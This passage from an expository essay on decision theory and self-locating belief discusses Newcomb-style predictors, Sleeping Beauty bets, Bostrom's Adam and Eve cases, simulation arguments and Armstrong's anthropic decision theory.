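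We can model our 75% predictor in the same way. It tosses a coin, and on heads it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails it simulates her and fills the box only if the simulated chooser takes that box alone. So she makes one choice after heads and two after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder thinks the probability that she is in the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer thinks it is 1/4. With $1,000 in the transparent box, thirders and halfers should both take only the opaque box. But if we raise the $1,000 to $400,000, planning to take one box is worth $750,000 on average, and planning to take both is worth $650,000. A causal thirder still takes one box, because a third of $1 million is more than two thirds of $400,000, but a causal halfer takes both, because a quarter of $1 million is less than three quarters of $400,000. As with the absent-minded driver, causal reasoning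 supports the best plan when we combine it with thirding.

Not every predictor runs simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a chooser might still identify with the prediction, because she should treat anything certain to act exactly as she does like a copy of herself. That is hard to accept when the predictor has only read her DNA, as in the case of the gene for two-boxing, because the predictor's mind or machinery may then contain nobody who could wonder where they are.

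### How far the method goes

Cooper and colleagues set this question aside and ask how often beliefs of this kind would make the best policy, an assignment of probabilities to acts, acceptable to a causal reasoner. They judge a policy evidentially, by how well the agent can expect to do given that she follows it. A convinced two-boxer may therefore see no reason to want beliefs that support the policy that ranks best by this measure.

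In one of their examples, the twins Dorothea and Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea, mutual defection 2, defecting against a cooperator 5, and cooperating with a defector 0. Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug in between to make her forget, and counts as a cooperator only if she cooperates both times. She thinks much as Dorothea does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

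1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This formula describes two similar people rather than a simulation. But Theodora would behave the same way if, for each of her two choices, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas, so a thirder in Dorothea's place should assign probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being in one of the simulations. A causal reasoner with these beliefs has three policies that she has no reason to leave once she expects to follow them.

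| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | What the policy is worth to her |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

The last is her best policy, and the middle one is the worst. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is always among the acceptable ones when we can reproduce the others' behavior with a finite number of simulated choices, but they don't claim that a causal reasoner will find it. If Dorothea adjusts her probabilities gradually, as Skyrms proposed, she reaches 88% when she starts above 36% and ends up always defecting when she starts below it.

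Many kinds of dependence don't fit this pattern exactly, such as when Theodora's probability involves a square root. As long as that probability changes smoothly with Dorothea's policy, Cooper and colleagues don't need the simulations. They assign Dorothea a higher probability of being Theodora the more strongly Theodora responds to small changes in Dorothea's policy, and prove that the best policy is again acceptable.

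The method fails when the predictor's response jumps as the chooser's probabilities change. For example, a predictor might fill the opaque box only if the chooser is exactly 50% likely to take it alone. No finite number of simulated choices could distinguish 50% from 50.1%, and no single choice by a simulated chooser would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, a causal reasoner could not accept the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about where she is. They count her beliefs as reasonable if she gives some probability to being each exact copy of herself that may exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot occur.

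### Adam, Eve and the deer

A belief about where one is can also make a choice seem like evidence about events that have nothing to do with the chooser. Explaining this requires general versions of halfing and thirding, which *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person gives each possible world its ordinary probability. Within each world, she reasons as if she had been picked at random from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself among. Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she had been picked at random from all the observers who might exist, so a world with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. In Sleeping Beauty, where the observers are her awakenings, the probability of heads is 1/2 under self-sampling and 1/3 under self-indication.

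The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a story about Adam and Eve in 2001 to show where self-sampling can lead. They know that they are the first two humans. Adam is hungry and wants a wounded deer to limp past, a one in a thousand chance. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a deer appears. Suppose that 10 billion people will eventually live if they have a child, and that otherwise the two of them will be the only humans ever to exist.

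If a deer comes, Adam is certain to be among the first two humans. If none comes, his chance of being among them is 2 in 10 billion. Multiplying these probabilities by the ordinary chances of a deer coming or not coming gives odds of about five million to one that the deer will come. Without the resolution, the chance is one in a thousand. So if Adam accepts self-sampling and counts all humans in his reference class, he should, under EDT, make the resolution to get his dinner. A follower of CDT would see no point in making it, because it doesn't cause a deer to come.

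In another of Bostrom's stories, a serpent uses the same reasoning to persuade the couple that they can safely have sex. This case is harder for causal reasoners because CDT can support either choice, depending on what Adam first expects to do. Suppose that sex is worth 1 to Adam, that being expelled from Eden if Eve conceives is worth −10, and that the ordinary chance of conception is a half. If he is sure that they will refrain, he has no evidence against that figure, so he values sex at 1 − 5 = −4. If he is sure that they won't refrain, his place at the start of history suggests that Eve would not conceive, and the risk falls to about one in five billion. Adam's leaning towards sex, like Paul's towards the button, is therefore evidence about what the act would cause. Paul's leaning makes pressing the button look worse, but Adam's makes sex look better than refraining once he is more than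 89% sure that they will have it.

Under self-indication, neither story is strange. The crowded world gets five billion times the weight because it contains five billion times as many observers, but the chance of being one of the first two in it is five billion times smaller. These factors cancel, so the deer's appearance and the conception have their ordinary chances whatever Adam decides. Self-sampling gives the same result if Adam's reference class includes only people who know what he knows.

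This shows that Adam's resolution is evidence about the deer only if he reasons about his place in history in a particular way. It doesn't show that self-indication is right. Someone who accepts self-indication and doesn't know how early in history she lives must think a crowded world much more likely just because she exists. Armstrong also notes that the assumption breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite.

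### Running simulations of people like us

Some philosophers think that if a civilization used powerful computers to simulate billions of observers, it would learn that it was probably in a simulation itself. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, argues that we are probably in a simulation, given certain assumptions about computers and evidence, but denies that running simulations would generally make this more likely.

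He begins with what we should expect if we are not in a simulation. Suppose that in that case there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people like us for every real one. Someone who knows nothing else about herself should think she is 9 times as likely to be real in a world without simulations as to be real in a world with them. In a world with them, she is 100 times as likely to be simulated as real. Overall, then, she should think she is 10 times as likely to be simulated as real, even though simulations probably wouldn't exist if she were real.

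Suppose we are about to run such simulations ourselves. Thomas cites Bostrom and Preston Greene as holding that this should make us confident that we are simulated. Thomas also quotes Jenkins, who expects whoever is running our world to end it when the people inside can run worlds of their own, to avoid simulations within simulations. If Jenkins is right, and deciding to run simulations is evidence that we are simulated, EDT may give us a reason not to run them.

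Thomas answers that running simulations could instead be evidence that one isn't simulated. He imagines that people in the real world create 100 simulated worlds, that people in each of those create 100 more, and that the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. Before people know whether they will run any, the odds that they are simulated are 10,100 to 1. People who find themselves running simulations can rule out those 10,000. Of the 101 worlds that remain, 100 are simulated, so the odds fall to 100 to 1, though these people are still very probably simulated.

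In general, running simulations raises the odds that you are in one only if simulated people are more likely than real people to run them. Thomas sees no reason why they would be. Simulating a world that contains its own simulations takes extra computing power, and someone studying the early twenty-first century might end the simulation before the people in it could run their own.

The worry seems justified in at least one kind of case. Suppose the only simulations anyone would run are 100 exact repetitions of the events leading up to this decision. If the original people decide to run them, 101 groups face the decision and all decide the same way. If the original people decide against it, only they ever face the decision. A group that decides to run the simulations should therefore put its chance of being simulated at 100/101, while a group that decides against it can be sure it is real.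 Thomas acknowledges that exact duplicates may complicate his argument.

Even then, only a follower of EDT would treat this news as a reason not to run the simulations. A causal reasoner might also refuse, but out of fear that running them would provoke whoever is in charge to shut her world down.

### Counting the same copies twice

EDT and self-indication both take copies into account. A thirder, following self-indication, thinks tails is more likely because there are more awakenings after tails. A follower of EDT thinks more is at stake after tails because she will make the same choice at both awakenings. Someone who reasons in both ways may count the second awakening twice.

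Armstrong illustrates this with a decision for Beauty. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she can work out that if she buys at x pounds each time, she will lose x after heads and gain 2(1 − x) after tails, so with a fair coin the coupons are worth buying at any price below 67p. When she wakes, the highest price she will pay depends on both her probabilities and her decision theory.

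| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT | 50p | 67p |
| Follows EDT | 67p | 80p |

Two of the four combinations agree with the plan she made on Sunday. This fits Armstrong's remark that a follower of EDT who accepts self-sampling generally acts like a follower of CDT who accepts self-indication. An evidential thirder pays too much, since at 75p she loses 75p after heads and gains only 50p after tails.

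The same combination would mislead the absent-minded driver. A driver who is a thirder gives extra weight to trips on which he passes two junctions. If he also treats his choice of p as settling what he does at both junctions, he will drive on with probability 0.53 instead of 0.67, and average 1.28 a trip instead of 1.33.

The mistake can become much larger with more copies. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, discusses an example by Paul Christiano, in which a calculator that is right 99% of the time confirms a mathematical claim that was as likely to be true as false. Christiano thinks one should obviously bet as if the claim were 99% likely to be true. Suppose that 100 copies of a person each use such a calculator and that exactly 99 get the right answer. A copy whose calculator confirms the claim should be 99% sure of it under self-indication. If she cares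 about all the copies and follows EDT, she will also count 99 winning bets if the claim is true but only her own losing bet if it is false, so she will risk $1,000 to win $1. Together, the copies win $99 if the claim is true and lose $1,000 if it is false.

Briggs devised a pair of bets that an evidential thirder will accept and be sure to lose money on. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. Each bet looks good to her when it is offered. After heads she wakes once and ends up with 15.20 − 19.90, and after tails she wakes twice and ends up with 2 · 5.10 − 14.90, so she loses $4.70 either way. From Sunday's point of view, the waking bets alone lose $4.85 on average.

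### Deciding without the probabilities

Armstrong's solution, anthropic decision theory, has Beauty consider what would happen if all the awakened Beauties made the same decision, and weigh the results by the ordinary probability of the coin. She no longer asks how likely tails is when she wakes up, so the second awakening counts only once, as part of what is at stake.

The most she should pay for the coupon depends on what she cares about. To maximize the total money that all the Beauties receive, she should pay up to 67p, like a thirder who follows CDT. To maximize the average amount per awakened Beauty, she should pay only up to 50p, because the second awakening adds nothing to the average. If the average also includes people who aren't involved in the bet, her limit rises to about 65p with ten such people and approaches 67p as their number grows. Armstrong compares this to a known difficulty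 for self-sampling, whose results also change with the size of the reference class.

Selfish Beauties are harder to deal with, particularly if the researchers create two people after tails instead of waking one person twice. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that after heads only one of them exists, with equal probability. If Beauty cares only about Beauty, she should pay up to 67p. If she also cares about Snow White when Snow White is the only one who exists, she should pay up to 50p. So people who call themselves selfish can agree about the coin and still disagree about how much to pay for a bet on it.

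Armstrong's argument about selfish people relies on the principle that only outcomes in which the copies choose alike are relevant. He admits that a causal theorist could object that this principle assumes an evidential approach from the start. He replies that even causal reasoners would want other people, including their own future copies, to follow it. But wanting others to follow a principle is not always a reason to follow it oneself, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

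Armstrong extends anthropic decision theory to people who are not exact copies with what he calls a self-confirming linking. A linking is a restriction on the decisions that two people could jointly make, and it is self-confirming if it would become true because both people believed it. "We will decide alike" can be self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not if the two reason in the same way, because they would both act on it and do the same thing. A follower of the theory accepts any self-confirming linking with someone who would do likewise. This does not settle how people with different aims should divide the gains, and Armstrong says only that following the theory allows certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

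We can apply his approach to Adam. If Adam cares about everyone's total welfare, he should bet on the deer as if its chance were one in a thousand, whatever he has resolved. If he cares about average welfare, losing the bet barely changes the average in a world of 10 billion people, but winning changes it a lot in a world of two. So he will bet as if the deer were almost certain to come, even though he agrees that its ordinary chance is one in a thousand.

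### Whether beliefs should answer to bets

DiGiovanni thinks that an evidential thirder can keep both her beliefs and her decision theory. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the bet on waking, because she can see then that it is bad. If she can't, she will wake up thinking that tails is likely and that her choice settles two bets if the coin landed tails. DiGiovanni sees no reason why she should then decide as if it were still Sunday. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but that doesn't show that she is wrong to accept the second when she can't undo the first.

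This answers the charge of inconsistency better than the charge of double counting. A Beauty who thinks this way would pay up to $4.85 on Sunday to stop herself from betting later, even though she expects to learn nothing surprising and to want the same things. Followers of EDT are already willing to pay to avoid seeing what is in the box in Newcomb's problem, so some of them may not mind. Critics who think a rational person should be able to carry out her best plan without restricting her later choices will probably see this as another reason to reject the combination.

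DiGiovanni also argues that the trouble arises only if Beauty follows EDT and cares about the money she wins at other awakenings. If she should give up thirding for that reason, her probability of heads would depend on her decision theory and on how selfish she is. Someone unsure about EDT would have to adjust that probability to match her doubts. DiGiovanni calls this "bizarrely ad hoc" and thinks people should choose between the assumptions on epistemic grounds, such as whether they were more likely to exist in a world with more observers.

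Becoming a halfer doesn't always prevent a guaranteed loss. DiGiovanni cites a case by Vincent Conitzer in which even an evidential halfer accepts a series of bets that together guarantee one. The defense of halfing assumes that exactly those people who share her evidence will act as she does, but in Conitzer's case, people with different evidence act alike.

The argument about what beliefs are for also applies to Cooper and colleagues, who look for beliefs that would make a causal reasoner accept the best policy. A chooser who knows that a predictor works by simulating people has a reason, apart from the money, to wonder whether she is in the simulation. If she knows that the predictor only looked at her DNA, believing that she might be in a simulation would make her richer, but that is no evidence that she is in one.
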